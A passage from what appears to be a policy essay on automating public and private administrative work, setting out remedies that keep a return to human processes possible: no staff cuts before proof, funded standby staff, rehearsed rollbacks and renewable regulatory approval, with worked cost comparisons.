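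This argument is much more speculative than the evidence on payroll errors. It depends on AI replacing people in most important roles. Earlier waves of automation moved many workers into other jobs and left them with votes and wages. Voters could also tax the gains from AI to support people. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters' political power may weaken once governments no longer depend on their labour or taxes. Neither side can settle this by looking at past automation, because no earlier technology could do so much of people's work.

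A more immediate problem is that organisations rely on one another's staff. Ford could recruit engineers from its suppliers, and a payroll office that abandons its new system might hire clerks from neighbouring offices. If all those offices finish a compulsory 12-month period at about the same time, that reserve disappears. Each may plan to recruit clerks if it has to roll back, but they can't all do so at once.

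Some researchers therefore want to slow adoption as a whole. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause serious harm. In their model, adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the harm they cause. A regulator following this reasoning would consider how many organisations had switched, as well as how long each had waited. It might let a tenth of benefit offices automate first and wait for their results before allowing more, which would also preserve a pool of experienced caseworkers.

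Kulveit and colleagues consider other measures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in some fields. These would last longer than a trial period but cost more, because the organisation would keep paying for human involvement even when the system was working well. A country that adopted them alone would face the same competitive pressure as a single firm that did so. McCradden's proposal for compulsory silent trials in hospitals is much easier to adopt, but the trials are meant to test whether a tool works locally and would not by themselves keep anyone's skills in use.

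### Ways to keep a return possible

The simplest remedy is to forbid staff cuts until the new system has been shown to work. This would have stopped the Commonwealth Bank from announcing redundancies after a few weeks of call data. However, an employer can obey such a rule and still lose a fifth of its staff each year by not filling vacancies. The rule should therefore require a minimum number of trained people, and an employer that falls below it should have to recruit or pay retention bonuses. Those bonuses may cost less than rehiring people who have lost trust in the employer.

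A no-cuts rule protects the organisation only until it meets the standard of proof. After that, the organisation could pay for standby capacity. The office with 50,000 cases a month might keep 40 trained people, most of whom normally do other work, and have each decide some cases unaided every month. In an emergency they could handle 18,000 cases a month, if the office had kept enough software licences and could spare these staff from their other duties. That is just over a third of the total, so the office would need to decide in advance which cases come first, such as those of claimants with no other income.

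Standby capacity costs less than double running but is less likely to work. Suppose double running costs £200,000 a month and gives the office a 90 per cent chance of returning successfully, while standby costs £60,000 and gives it a 60 per cent chance. The extra loss without a return is again £10 million:

| Monthly risk of a serious fault | Net monthly benefit of double running | Net monthly benefit of standby |
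|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£110,000 | £0 |
| 3% | £70,000 | £120,000 |
| 10% | £700,000 | £540,000 |

Double running is the better choice when the monthly risk is above about 4.7 per cent. A risk that high is most likely just after a system is introduced or substantially changed. Standby is better when the risk is between 1 and about 4.7 per cent, but below 1 per cent it costs more than it is worth. An organisation could move from double running to standby when the risk falls, as long as it can still move back.

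Those success rates are guesses until someone tests them. In a rehearsed rollback, the office switches off the automated system for a few days and has people decide real cases with the old tools. It records how long they take to start, how many cases they finish and how many they get wrong. A rehearsal can expose problems that a written plan would miss, such as an expired password or an outdated tax table. The rehearsal should last long enough for a queue to form, because staff who cope well on the first morning may struggle by the fourth day.

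Rehearsals disrupt the service, and people who are out of practice may make mistakes that affect real claimants. An independent check of their decisions before they take effect would reduce that risk. Rehearsals may still be worth the expense. If they raised the chance of a successful return from 60 to 80 per cent, and the monthly risk of needing to return were 3 per cent, rehearsals would avoid an expected loss of £60,000 a month, or £720,000 a year.

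Renewable approval deals most directly with faults that appear after a fixed parallel period ends. A regulator could approve an automated system for a year at a time. Before each renewal, the organisation would have to show that the current version still performs well on its retained human sample and that a recent rehearsal met its targets. If it could not, it would have to restore human checks or return to the old process. The regulator could ask for more frequent renewals when the law or the underlying model was changing quickly, and less frequent ones when little had changed.

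Renewal can become a formality, especially if the regulator has few staff or depends on the supplier for its evidence. It also fails as a safeguard if the organisation has let the old process decay, since a regulator will hesitate to switch off a benefits system when claimants can't be paid without it. The conditions for approval therefore need to include standby staff and rehearsals from the start.

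| Remedy | What it protects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No staff cuts before proof | Staff numbers during the parallel run | Protection ends when the system passes |
| Funded standby capacity | Staff and skill after cutover | Can handle only part of the work |
| Rehearsed rollback | The old software, records and procedures | Disrupts the service and may miss problems of a long outage |
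| Renewable approval | The authority to refuse a system that has changed or worsened | An empty threat if no human process remains |

The remedies also differ in who can remove them. A manager under pressure can cancel a rehearsal or move standby staff to other work within a week. Money set aside for standby staff is safer if the organisation needs its regulator's consent to spend it on anything else. If a missed rehearsal automatically brings the next renewal forward, it is also harder to ignore.
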